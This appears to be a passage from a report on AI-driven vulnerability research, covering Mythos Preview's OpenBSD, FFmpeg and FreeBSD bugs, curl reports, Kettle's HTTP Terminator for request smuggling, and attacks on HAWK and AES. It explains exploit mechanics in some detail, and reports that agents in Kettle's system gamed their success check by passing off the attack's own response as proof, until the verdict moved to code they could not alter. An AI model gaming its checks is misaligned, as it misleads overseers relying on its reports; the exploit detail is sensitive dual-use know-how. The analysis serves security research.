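Mythos Preview's best-known find is a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When OpenBSD sends data over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiving computer confirms which ones have arrived. Since 1998 the receiver has been able to confirm separate ranges, so OpenBSD resends only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, called holes.

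Suppose OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the other computer has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one hole, from 11 to 14. An attacker at the other end can crash OpenBSD as follows.

1. **A missing check.** Each confirmation gives the start and end of a range. OpenBSD checked that the end was among the bytes it had sent, but did not check the start. This is usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming 1 to 10.
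2. **A condition that looks impossible.** If a range covers a hole, OpenBSD deletes the hole. If a range starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, here 20, OpenBSD adds a new hole at the end of the list. A single range shouldn't be able to do both, because it would have to start no later than byte 11 and also after byte 20.
3. **Integer wraparound.** To decide which of two byte numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and looked at the sign of the result. It stored the result in a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so anything larger turns negative. The attacker sends a range that starts at 2,147,483,665 and ends at 14. Subtracting 11 from the start gives 2,147,483,654, which is too large and becomes negative, so the range seems to start before the hole. Subtracting 20 gives 2,147,483,645, which just fits, so the range also seems to start after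 byte 20.
4. **A null pointer.** OpenBSD deletes the only hole and then tries to attach a new one to the last hole in the list. The list is now empty, so the pointer to its last hole refers to nothing, and writing through it crashes the machine.

Carlini and colleagues write that the bug let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. They ran the procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

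The bug is a recombination in this report's terms, because all of its elements were already known. Missing range checks, integer overflows and null pointers all had entries on MITRE's list, and a remote crash is a known harm. But the elements had to fit together exactly, and apparently nobody had noticed in 27 years that they did.

The bug would also be hard for a fuzzer to hit. In the example above, fewer than ten of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions. A real connection has more bytes in transit, so more numbers would work, but they would still be a tiny fraction of the total. Coverage guidance helps little, because each comparison happens in a single step. The model could instead look for a number that makes the seemingly impossible condition true.

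### Two more old bugs

The FFmpeg bug that fuzzers missed is simpler. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of 16-bit numbers recording which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. It marks empty entries with −1, which is stored as 65,535 in 16 bits. The counter that numbers the slices was not limited to 16 bits, so an attacker could make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg decoded the last slice, it treated an empty entry beyond the edge of the picture as part of that slice and wrote outside its allocated memory.

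The mistaken use of −1 dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues thought the vulnerability would be hard to exploit for anything worse than a crash. It is a new instance of an old class, the out-of-bounds write. It also resembles the SQLite bug, in which −1 had a special meaning that part of the program ignored. A model that had learned to treat special values as a likely source of bugs could have found both.

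A 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another operating system, took no such ingenuity to find. Its file server copied data from the network into a space with 96 bytes free, after checking only that the data was no longer than 400 bytes. An attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end of that space and take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model can search even the files that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. The Graz researchers had put off looking for Meltdown for much the same reason.

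### Flaws that don't crash the program

Anthropic's team concentrated on memory bugs partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. All 112 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported in Firefox were real. The team also chose them because much critical software is written in C and C++, because the easy ones were already gone, and because it knew the subject. The published examples of Mythos Preview's finds therefore lean towards one old family of bugs for reasons that have little to do with the model.

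Carlini and colleagues also looked for *logic bugs*, where the code does something its specification or security model forbids without making any illegal memory access. They report several ways to log in without a password or become an administrator. In one Linux flaw, the kernel gave a program, by design, an address that should have been secret. Crash detectors would not catch any of these bugs.

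By early November Anthropic had listed 95 published CVE records, the standard entries for individual vulnerabilities, although a few cover the same finding as another record. Sixty-five involve reading or writing outside the permitted memory, or using memory after releasing it. The other 30, among them the Ghost flaw, include bugs that allow forged certificates, bypassed logins or SQL injection.

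One of the logic bugs was in wolfSSL, an encryption library. The type of digital signature involved consists largely of two numbers that only the holder of a secret key should be able to compute. The library accepted a signature in which both numbers were zero, so anyone could forge a signature for any message. Neil Madden had shown in 2022 that Java had the same flaw with a related type of signature. Another wolfSSL function decrypted messages without checking the tag that proves nobody has altered them.

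To recognise some bugs, an auditor must judge what the code is meant to do. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview can tell that a login function should admit only authorised users, even when the code lets in others. Older tools mostly couldn't do this. Coverity ignored a comment that could have helped it find Heartbleed, and Engler and colleagues had to infer rules from what most of the code did. A language model can also use names, comments and published protocols, which lets it find bugs specific to one application.

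But these are familiar properties, since people already agree that a login should keep strangers out and that nobody should be able to forge a signature. These findings show that a learned oracle can recognise a known harm without a separate rule for each program. To recognise a new harm, it would have to judge something a failure when the people who wrote the specification had not.

Mythos Preview also joins separate vulnerabilities into a single attack. Linux places its kernel at a random address, so a flaw that lets an attacker write to memory is of little use until another flaw reveals where to write. In one case the model used one flaw to find the kernel, a second to read an important record, and a third to write to memory that the kernel had released. It then filled memory with copies of a chosen object so that one of them lay where the write would land. Carlini and colleagues have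 nearly a dozen examples of such chains. These are recombinations too, and attackers have long chained vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview is also far better than Opus 4.6 at building attacks. When Carlini and colleagues had both models try to turn a set of Firefox bugs into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The class names in the public records don't show whether any finding was a new kind of bug, because Anthropic chooses them from a list. The list includes "other", but the only CVE record with that label describes a stack buffer overflow in LibreOffice, which is one of the oldest kinds of bug.

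### Stenberg's verdict on curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has seen more AI bug reports than almost anyone. Curl is a tool for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), he wrote that the findings of AI tools felt much like those of ordinary code analysers and were mostly small slips, such as mixed-up variables.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, May 2026) describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code with Mythos Preview. Someone with access to the model ran the scan and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty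 other bugs, nearly all of them real.

Stenberg concluded that AI tools were much better than traditional analysers, but that they found new instances of the usual errors. He had not seen any AI report a vulnerability "of a novel kind or something totally new". His experience covered Mythos Preview and several other AI tools, which had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl.

The scan's method may have contributed to this result. It used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants, so part of the search targeted known kinds of bug from the start. According to the report, bugs in curl's most heavily used parts were also unlikely because people had tested them so thoroughly, and the scan found none there. That may well have been correct, but the same assumption had kept the FreeBSD bug from being found.

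Stenberg has since published a good deal about AI reports but does not seem to have revised his verdict on novelty. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he calls the tools "good at spotting broken patterns" and adds that new findings tend to be less serious. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he credits the security firm Aisle and its AI tools with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual had ever found.

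The most serious recent flaw in curl was also of a known kind. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as a use-after-free, a "classic problem" in languages like C. AI probably helped to find it, since by late October every vulnerability report curl had received for some months had involved AI to some extent.

Memory bugs are a minority in curl, however. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, of which a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14. Stenberg also describes a trend in which models try "crazy sequences or option combinations" until curl does something unexpected. Curl has so many options that the combinations are almost endless, and he thinks most of them would never occur in practice. The models are searching for recombinations here, and so far this has mainly created work for curl's volunteers.

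A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that no bugs are left. On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find no more bugs in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list. The next day he counted 29 reports from Aisle's system. According to the firm's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), six of the flaws its system found became published vulnerabilities.

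In November curl's maintainers assessed 45 vulnerabilities reported by a scanning service that Anthropic runs. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed only five, judging 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. One report was backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

The 11% confirmation rate for the curl reports is far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard because curl's maintainers applied a stricter standard. The outside firms mostly judge whether a flaw is real, and count it even if it lies outside what the project tries to defend against. Curl's maintainers also consider whether it could hurt a user, and they had recently raised their standard. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, so the model is good at noticing that code is wrong but much worse at judging whether the problem matters.

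### Why the findings belong to old classes

One explanation is that models match patterns. They have trained on thousands of descriptions of overflows and injections, so they find similar bugs. The similarity between the SQLite and FFmpeg bugs fits this explanation, as do the variant hunts. The OpenBSD bug fits less well, since no single pattern describes it. A model could have matched each element separately, but it still had to work out how an attacker could satisfy two conditions that seem contradictory. If this is pattern matching, many human researchers seem to rely on it too, since many of the zero-days Stone studied were variants of earlier bugs.

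The other explanation is that nearly all the bugs left to find belong to old classes, so that even a perfect auditor would report old classes. A rough calculation supports it. MITRE's list gains about seven entries a year, while people disclose more than 10,000 vulnerabilities a month, or 120,000 a year. If each new entry corresponds to one first example, about one vulnerability in 17,000 is the first of its class. Among the 6,009 findings that outside firms confirmed for Anthropic, one would then expect

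6,009 × 7/120,000 ≈ 0.35

first examples. An auditor that drew its findings at random from everything people disclose would have about a 70% chance of reporting no new class at all. For curl's 81 vulnerabilities the expected number is about 0.005, so Stenberg's experience is what one would predict whether or not the tools have any such limit.

This calculation is weak because it counts only flaws that people have recognised as flaws. The same calculation in 1997 would have shown that almost every known vulnerability belonged to an old class. Yet many websites that used a database were probably open to SQL injection, and a perfect auditor examining them would have reported it repeatedly. The low rate of new classes measures how often people recognise one. The calculation therefore explains why a model that judges failures as people do would rarely find a new class, but nobody knows how many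 unrecognised classes today's software contains.

People's choices also affect which bugs get recorded. Anthropic's team favoured bugs that AddressSanitizer could confirm, and had a second copy of the model discard reports that weren't "interesting". Curl's overwhelmed maintainers now dismiss more reports as ordinary bugs. Each choice is sensible, but together they would tend to filter out a finding that fits no known danger. The C shell crash of 1990 would probably have been classed as an ordinary bug under the same rules, and Microsoft dismissed SQL injection on similar grounds. One of the 36 ordinary bugs in curl could in principle be the first of a new class, though nothing suggests that any of them is.

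No one had asked these models to find a new kind of flaw, either. Big Sleep's developers asked for bugs similar to known ones, and Anthropic's team asked for a vulnerability, so a bug from a known class could satisfy either request.

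## The HTTP Terminator: an AI system built to invent attack techniques

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes another language-model system, which had the harder task of inventing attack techniques. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, a company that sells software for testing website security, named the system the HTTP Terminator. It generates ideas for attacks and tries them on live websites whose owners permit such tests. One of its ideas is the best evidence so far that a learned auditor can propose a new class of vulnerability, though a person had to notice that the idea mattered.

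### How two servers fall out of step

The system looks for request smuggling, which the HTTP Garden also searched for. In this type of attack, two servers disagree about where a request ends, which can let an attacker get past a filter or interfere with other visitors. A large website usually has a front-end server that receives everyone's requests and a back-end server that answers them. Under version 1.1 of HTTP, the rules that browsers and websites use to exchange messages, the front-end can send many visitors' requests down one connection, each directly after the last.

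Suppose an attacker sends a request that the front-end server reads as 100 bytes long and the back-end server reads as 60. The back-end answers after 60 bytes and treats the other 40 as the start of the next request. When another visitor's request arrives, the back-end joins it to those 40 bytes, so the visitor gets the answer to a request that the attacker partly wrote. Kettle calls this a desync attack because the two servers disagree about where each request begins.

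The leftover bytes can also form a complete request. The back-end then sends two responses where the front-end expects one. The front-end gives the extra response to the next visitor, and that visitor's own response goes to whoever sends the next request. If the attacker sends that request, they may receive a cookie that lets them log in as the visitor. Kettle calls this response queue poisoning.

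Request smuggling is an old class of attack, which *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020* (Klein, 2020) dates to a 2005 paper by Klein, Chaim Linhart, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin. Little work followed for almost a decade, until Regis Leroy took up the subject in 2015 and Kettle in 2019. According to *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Kettle, 2025), websites had by then spent six years on defences that hid the problem without fixing it.

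Kettle chose this subject for the HTTP Terminator because he had spent four years on it and given four conference talks about it. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) explains that he would therefore know if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery. Few other cases in this field have had a judge so able to spot a false claim of novelty.

However, new request smuggling flaws are fairly easy to find. *The Silent Danger in HTTP* reports 17 new ones, found through differential testing of 19 HTTP programs. So Kettle needed a stricter definition of novelty than finding another flaw. He counted four things as novel: a new trigger (a kind of request that makes the servers disagree), a new pattern that triggers can follow, a new class of desync, and a new way to exploit a desync. He also treated an idea as only a lead until it worked on someone else's live website. His classes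 of desync are mostly subdivisions of what this report treats as a single class, request smuggling.

### From 138 specifications to 30,000 candidates

Kettle modelled the system on his own way of working, which he divides into four stages. *Ideation* produces ideas, *evaluation* tests which work, and *weaponization* turns a working idea into a demonstrated attack on a particular site. In the last stage, the *cascade*, each discovery becomes the starting point for others.

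He first tried to generate ideas by asking a model for requests that would expose bugs in web servers, with the instruction "Novel techniques only". He left out the words "desync" and "smuggling" to avoid steering it towards known attacks. The results were very rarely new, and many looked as though the model had copied them from his own past research. The best were obscure enough that a newcomer might have mistaken them for discoveries.

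Kettle then copied human researchers, who read technical specifications for ideas. He gave the system 138 specifications covering HTTP and email, and it split them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. For each fragment, the model had to propose one to five triggers that used it. After removing duplicates, the system had 30,000 triggers.

The specifications are public, so the model had presumably trained on most of them already, and the fragments contained little that was new to it. But they gave it a different starting point each time, much as random changes do for a fuzzer. In that sense the search was built for recombination, because it joined a sentence from a specification to a harm already well known in the field.

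The trigger that exposed the most sites came from a sentence about a label that servers put on certain responses. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to that sentence, because it concerned responses and the attack uses requests. He had also never seen a label of that type cause a desync. The model proposed putting the label on a request with an elaborate structure underneath. That request didn't work on any site, but a simpler one with the same label worked on several makes of server and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.

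### An oracle that doesn't name the attack

The system tested its candidates around the clock on 30,000 websites, sending each less than one request per second. It also varied the triggers and combined them with one another, so that after a long enough run it would have tried over a billion on each site. The test itself is simple:

1. Send an ordinary request and check that it gets a consistent response.
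2. Send a candidate trigger over a separate connection.
3. Send the ordinary request again and see whether the response has changed.

If a request for the home page produces an error because of what someone sent on another connection, the servers have failed to keep two visitors' traffic separate. The test assumes nothing about what the altered response will look like, so in Kettle's words it can detect "even desync classes that I don't know exist". The system tries known forms of attack only afterwards, to see whether the trigger fits one of them. About 700 sites, or roughly 2.3%, were vulnerable.

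Like the comparison that exposed Zenbleed, this oracle checks a general property and can catch new causes of a known harm. No part of the oracle is learned, because a person chose the property and wrote the check. The language model supplied only the things to try.

The oracle also misses attacks that don't harm anyone else's response. Kettle noticed this by accident, when a bug in his own software garbled one of the triggers and the garbled version made an investing website leak the contents of its memory. The oracle flagged the leak only because it randomly changed the response's status code. Kettle realised that the system must be causing other kinds of dangerous behaviour without flagging them.

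He therefore added a detector for responses that mixed text with binary data. It found more memory leaks and a server that answered one request with two different responses. Kettle calls this response forking and considers it a new class of desync, but he couldn't exploit it on that site. He then added checks for other signs of a doubled response. These led to a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used front-end. The model had produced the trigger by mistake when it failed to follow its instructions and wrote a different type of attack.

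The Hacker News (2026) rightly separates this "human-guided discovery cascade" from what the system did by itself. At each step, a person looked at an odd result, decided it mattered and widened the oracle to catch more like it.

Language models did badly when Kettle let them act as the oracle. In the weaponization stage, agents had to show that each of the 700 sites could leak other people's responses. They kept mistaking a normal feature of HTTP for a successful attack, an error that Kettle associates with under-trained beginners. Some also got round the check on their work by submitting a description that matched the response to the attack itself and presenting it as proof of a victim's response. Kettle moved the decision about whether an attack had worked into ordinary code that the model couldn't alter, blocked the loopholes one by one, and eventually eliminated the false positives.

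With that code in place, the agents could do original work on their own. Response queue poisoning often fails because the front-end detects the extra response and closes the connection. The only known remedy was to send huge numbers of requests very quickly. Kettle had an agent propose ways to make the attack more reliable, and the system tested all sixteen ideas on every vulnerable site. Only one held up in testing. Kettle named it the dangling-byte technique, and it removed the timing problem on many sites. It is a new method of exploitation rather than a new class of flaw, but no person suggested it or picked it out of the sixteen.

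### Could a model reinvent an unpublished technique?

Kettle also ran an experiment close to a held-out test. Any large model's training data includes years of published research on request smuggling, so he chose a technique he had invented and used but never published. He asked the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic a question to which that technique was a good answer.

Kettle calls the technique the protocol ruler. A front-end sometimes rewrites parts of a request before passing it on, and an attacker can find out which parts by measuring changes in length. Almost every server limits the length of a header (one of the labelled lines at the top of a request). In Kettle's example, the limit was 64,040 characters. When he replaced two ordinary letters with an unusual two-byte sequence, he reached the limit at 64,030. The front-end must have been expanding that sequence by 10 bytes, although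 nothing in the response showed it directly.

| What Kettle gave the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A plain question about detecting a front-end's changes | 0% |
| A narrower question that ruled out one common answer | 5% |
| The addition of a related technique as inspiration | 0% |
| Inspiration, with a newer model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30% |

The third result surprised Kettle. The related technique was the one from which he had himself derived the protocol ruler. It finds out whether a server tries to connect to an address by sending one name just within the permitted length and another that is one character too long, then comparing the server's response times. Kettle had carried over the idea of a length limit, but the models kept proposing timing attacks.

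This is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an idea already encountered. Kettle concludes that every extra sentence in a prompt risks contaminating the output, which is why he fed the HTTP Terminator such small fragments. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) also highlights the finding that more context can make a model less creative.

A model can anchor on its training as well as on its prompt. The early triggers that resembled Kettle's old papers are one sign of this. Another is that the agents treated reusing the attacker's own connection as essential to a smuggling attack. When Kettle disabled connection reuse because it was causing their false alarms, they gave up. Similarly, trust in Intel's testing discouraged the processor researchers from trying something that would have worked.

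Small fragments also have a drawback, because a model given three sentences at a time will presumably miss a connection between sentences hundreds of pages apart.

The rise to 30% suggests that anchoring is becoming less of a problem, as Kettle says. But the test covers a single technique, and he does not report how many attempts the percentages are based on. He also does not give the newer model's score without the inspiration, so the gain could come from better use of the inspiration or from a model that is better at the question generally. The inspiration was also an unusually good clue, since the inventor knew it led to the answer. Somebody looking for a technique that doesn't exist yet couldn't choose a clue this way.

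Even a low success rate can be enough if there is a way to pick out the right answer. Otherwise, a good idea would go unnoticed among dozens of bad ones. At a 5% success rate, sixty independent attempts have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one success, and at 30%, nine attempts do slightly better. The HTTP Terminator can identify working desync triggers automatically by trying each candidate on real servers. In the rediscovery test, Kettle could pick out the right answer because he already knew it.

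### Shared-Parser Confusion

The discovery Kettle considers among his most significant came from an attempt to automate the cascade. When he finds something odd, he tries to explain it and then asks what else the explanation would make possible. For each finding, the system gave a model the evidence and the fragment that had inspired the trigger. The model had to suggest one to three explanations and say whether any of them had security implications beyond that trigger. After the model answered, a second prompt told it that it wasn't thinking big enough.

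The system could test new triggers automatically, and these led to a few small findings. Kettle read its ideas for other kinds of attack himself, a step he describes as an afterthought. He thinks two of those ideas are worth further research. One concerns servers that copy part of a request into the first line of the response, and the other concerns caches that might store a fragment of a page as if it were the whole page. Neither has led to a working attack yet.

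The third idea came from the response label that had exposed more than 200 sites. The rule about this label was meant for responses, but a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests too. The model identified this flaw, and in some runs it generalized that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request".

Kettle named the class Shared-Parser Confusion, after the *parser*, the code that reads a message and works out its parts. An attacker looking for weak points in how a server handles requests would normally study the features of requests. If the server uses the same parser for requests and responses, the attacker can also try everything designed for responses, and the server's programmers may never have considered what those features do in a request. The idea also explained why some servers acted on an instruction to set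 a cookie in a request, which had puzzled Kettle because only a response should contain one.

So Kettle had already seen an example of the class, and possibly several, without recognising what they had in common. The model generalised from a single type of finding, whereas the three people who fully understood the format-string bug behind the C shell crash in 1990 did not generalise from that example.

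However, the system did not identify how valuable this statement was. The statement appeared intermittently, among other proposals, and the system could not test claims that went beyond desync attacks. Kettle picked it out, connected it to his older observations and searched for earlier publications. He writes that neither he nor the system would have discovered it alone. He doesn't say how many proposals he read to find the three good ones, so it is hard to judge how reliable the model is at this kind of reasoning. He reports that it made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see himself, even with heavy prompting.

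### How new was it?

The closest earlier work Kettle found is a series of attacks on the Apache web server that the security researcher Orange Tsai published in 2024. In one of them, the way Apache handled a redirect instruction let an attacker make the server send requests of its own. Kettle says the overlap is only partial, because Tsai focused on Apache and did not develop the idea into a class of attack that works on completely different servers.

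If that description is fair, the HTTP Terminator described a general class of which Tsai had already found an instance. Forristal gets the credit for SQL injection although Microsoft had seen the same behaviour, and by that standard a general statement counts as a discovery even when someone has already published an example. But Kettle both invented the system and judged that Tsai's work fell short of the general idea, and Tsai might disagree.

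Sharing a parser was an ordinary engineering decision that nobody had listed as a weakness, so an auditor that could only combine named weaknesses would not have found Shared-Parser Confusion. One could still call the technique a recombination, since programmers have always reused code and request smuggling dates from 2005.

Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* describes a much clearer recombination. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a way to overwhelm most major web servers in their default settings. It combined two methods known for a decade, one that makes a server allocate far more memory than the attacker sends and one that keeps the connection open so the server can't free the memory. Calif's researchers describe it as a combination of known methods and don't present it as a new class of attack.

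The attacks Kettle demonstrated using Shared-Parser Confusion are cases of request smuggling, so for now it is a new cause of a known harm. He expects it to yield many more notable attacks in the coming years, a prediction others can test. If they use it to break servers in ways unrelated to smuggling, the claim that it is a separate class will be much stronger.

### What the system did and what people did

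| Finding | The system's part | The human part |
|---|---|---|
| New desync triggers | Proposed them and confirmed them on live sites | Designed the test and judged which triggers were new |
| Dangling-byte technique | Proposed sixteen ideas and eliminated fifteen | Chose the problem |
| Requests that state their length twice | Proposed them months earlier and flagged one on a Meta server | Widened the detector, investigated the Meta server's response and fixed a bug that had blocked the rest |
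| Response forking | Set it off by accident | Added the detector and explained the behaviour |
| Apache Traffic Server zero-day | Produced the trigger and flagged the response | Widened the detector beforehand |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Stated the general idea in some runs | Recognised its importance and validated it |

Kettle lists the third of these among the things the system invented and proved autonomously, which is a little generous. His test software had been damaging every request that stated its length twice with the same number, so the system could not confirm its own idea. Kettle investigated the flagged response from Meta's server by hand, and two collaborators used the same kind of request to break into another company's login server. He looked for the reason the HTTP Terminator had missed the flaw only after that. Once he fixed the bug, the system found the flaw on most of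 one bank's public servers overnight and accidentally obtained one of the bank's secret keys.

Kettle answers the question in his title with "Absolutely", but adds that the system is most valuable with a researcher involved at the cascade. Press accounts put more weight on the researcher's role. WorldPing's *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop* repeats WIRED's headline. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, cites WIRED's coverage to say that experience and intuition mattered most in deciding which odd results to follow up. Risky Business, in *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), accepts that AI can do novel security research but warns against expecting it from a single prompt. These accounts all draw on Kettle's own, so they are not separate evidence that the findings were new.

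TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an opinion piece from a security consultancy, argues that AI's near-term advantage is the ability to keep trying well-understood attacks with little effort, rather than to find new classes of attack. Most of the HTTP Terminator's output fits that description, with thousands of attempts at one well-known class. Shared-Parser Confusion is the exception, and it arose because Kettle asked the model to look beyond the class he had built the system to attack. Stenberg had seen no AI tool report anything "totally new", but nobody had asked the tools he was judging to look beyond known classes.

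PortSwigger has a commercial interest in the story. In May, three months before the results came out, Risky Business' *Sponsored* (2026) promoted an interview in which Kettle and a colleague discussed building the research into Burp Suite, the company's main product. But Kettle's paper reports the zero scores, the novice mistakes and his own bugs in detail, and one of his stated aims was to push full autonomy until it failed. He also published the system's source code, so other researchers can check whether it generates new triggers. It is harder to use the code to check whether Shared-Parser Confusion deserves to be called a new class, and so far that judgment rests mainly on his knowledge of the field.

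## Claude's attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES

Kettle's system and the bug-hunting models before it looked for mistakes in software. *Cryptanalysis*, the study of how to break codes, can also target the mathematics that the software carries out. Anthropic's models had already found programming mistakes in encryption libraries such as wolfSSL. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in two cryptographic designs. These weaknesses would remain even in a program with no bugs.

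Lists of coding errors are little help in judging whether a weakness like this is new. MITRE's list has an entry for using a broken encryption method, but it applies only after someone has broken the method. It is usually clear what counts as a failure, though, because a scheme's designers publish an estimate of the work needed to recover a secret key, and an attack that needs less work is an advance. The harm is known beforehand, so only the method of attack can be new.

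### The hidden grid in HAWK

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Léo Ducas of Leiden University and several colleagues designed it to withstand quantum computers. After 18 months of evaluation, the American standards agency NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of its contest for such schemes (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*).

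HAWK hides a grid of points with whole-number coordinates. In two dimensions, the secret key could be the arrows (2, 1) and (5, 3). Adding and subtracting copies of these arrows reaches every point on the grid. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and a number that reflects the angle between them, 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13. Anyone who can use these numbers to work out how the arrows lie on the grid can forge signatures.

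With two arrows, the attacker can do this easily by looking for very short combinations. Subtracting the second arrow from three copies of the first gives an arrow with a squared length of 9 × 5 − 6 × 13 + 34 = 1, so it must lie along one of the grid's axes. But HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, has 512 dimensions. The time needed to find the shortest arrow grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so attackers try to reduce that number.

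A symmetry can do this. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, and a grid in 512 dimensions has an enormous number of symmetries. It is hard to describe one in terms of the public key without knowing the secret, though cryptographers knew of a few that anyone can compute. Van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK* (2025), proved that finding any other symmetry would at least halve the number of dimensions, and with it the bits of security. They took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but allowed that HAWK might be weaker than people assumed.

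Mythos Preview found a way to compute one. HAWK builds its coordinates from powers of a complex number called ζ, and the attack flips the sign of ζ, so that 3 + 2ζ becomes 3 − 2ζ. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe three steps:

1. Flipping the sign turns the secret key into a second key. The attacker knows neither, but the public key limits how the two can differ. The possible differences form a new grid, which anyone can compute and which has half as many dimensions as the original.
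2. The true difference is one of the shortest arrows in the new grid. An adapted version of an algorithm by Ducas finds these arrows by solving smaller problems, with at most 129 dimensions for HAWK-256. The designers had expected an attacker to need 211.
3. The difference gives the attacker a symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's method turns that symmetry into a working key.

Anthropic estimates that this cut the work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis put the earlier figure at 2⁶². They recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each within a few hours on a single server. The full-size versions are still impractical to break, although the estimated work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Larger keys would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.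 The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme from the contest on 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The person supervising them was not an expert on lattices, the mathematical term for these grids, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

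### How much was missing

The cryptographer Matthew Green judges that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. Specialists on the scheme largely agree. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing, and Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

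Yet Anthropic points out that HAWK had survived two years of expert review. This is a little unfair to the experts, who had only about a year to find the missing step after van Gent and Pulles published their theorem in June 2025. Other researchers were also making progress. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), posted two days after Anthropic's announcement, describes a weaker attack that uses a different route. For HAWK-512, it requires solving problems in 385 dimensions, compared with 513 for the earlier method and 257 for Mythos Preview's. Meltdown also had several discoverers once the related research had been published.

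The missing step may have been small, but it was not obvious. Straznickas and Weis write that every earlier attack of this type they knew of used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. Flipping the sign of ζ is just as simple, and NIST had asked for more study of this structure. Specialists may have kept using conjugation because it had worked before, much as the models in Kettle's rediscovery test kept proposing timing attacks.

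So Green's description seems right, but it doesn't make the result trivial. The attack recombines known parts and adds a new one, the half-sized grid, which the model supplied. Ducas argues that a final step like this is often easier than finding the right direction, which people had already done.

Establishing which parts were new also required experts. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit earlier work, and say that AI assistance makes proper attribution harder.

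### The Möbius Bridge

The second design, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is the most widely used cipher of its kind. It scrambles 16 bytes at a time, and its most common version does this in ten rounds. Nobody has come close to breaking all ten, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds. For an attacker who can obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, the best attack on seven rounds dated from 2013.

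The attack on 7-round AES was a *meet-in-the-middle* attack, as Nasr and Carlini explain in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. The attacker obtains the encryptions of 256 related messages and guesses enough of the key to undo the outermost rounds. This leaves a list of 256 values from the middle of the cipher. Only a tiny fraction of conceivable lists can occur there, and the attacker has stored those in a table. If the list is in the table, the guess is probably right. Each additional key byte the attacker has to guess can multiply the work by 256.

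In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir avoided guessing one byte because it affected only the order of the list. They identified the list by how often each value occurred, which is the same in any order.

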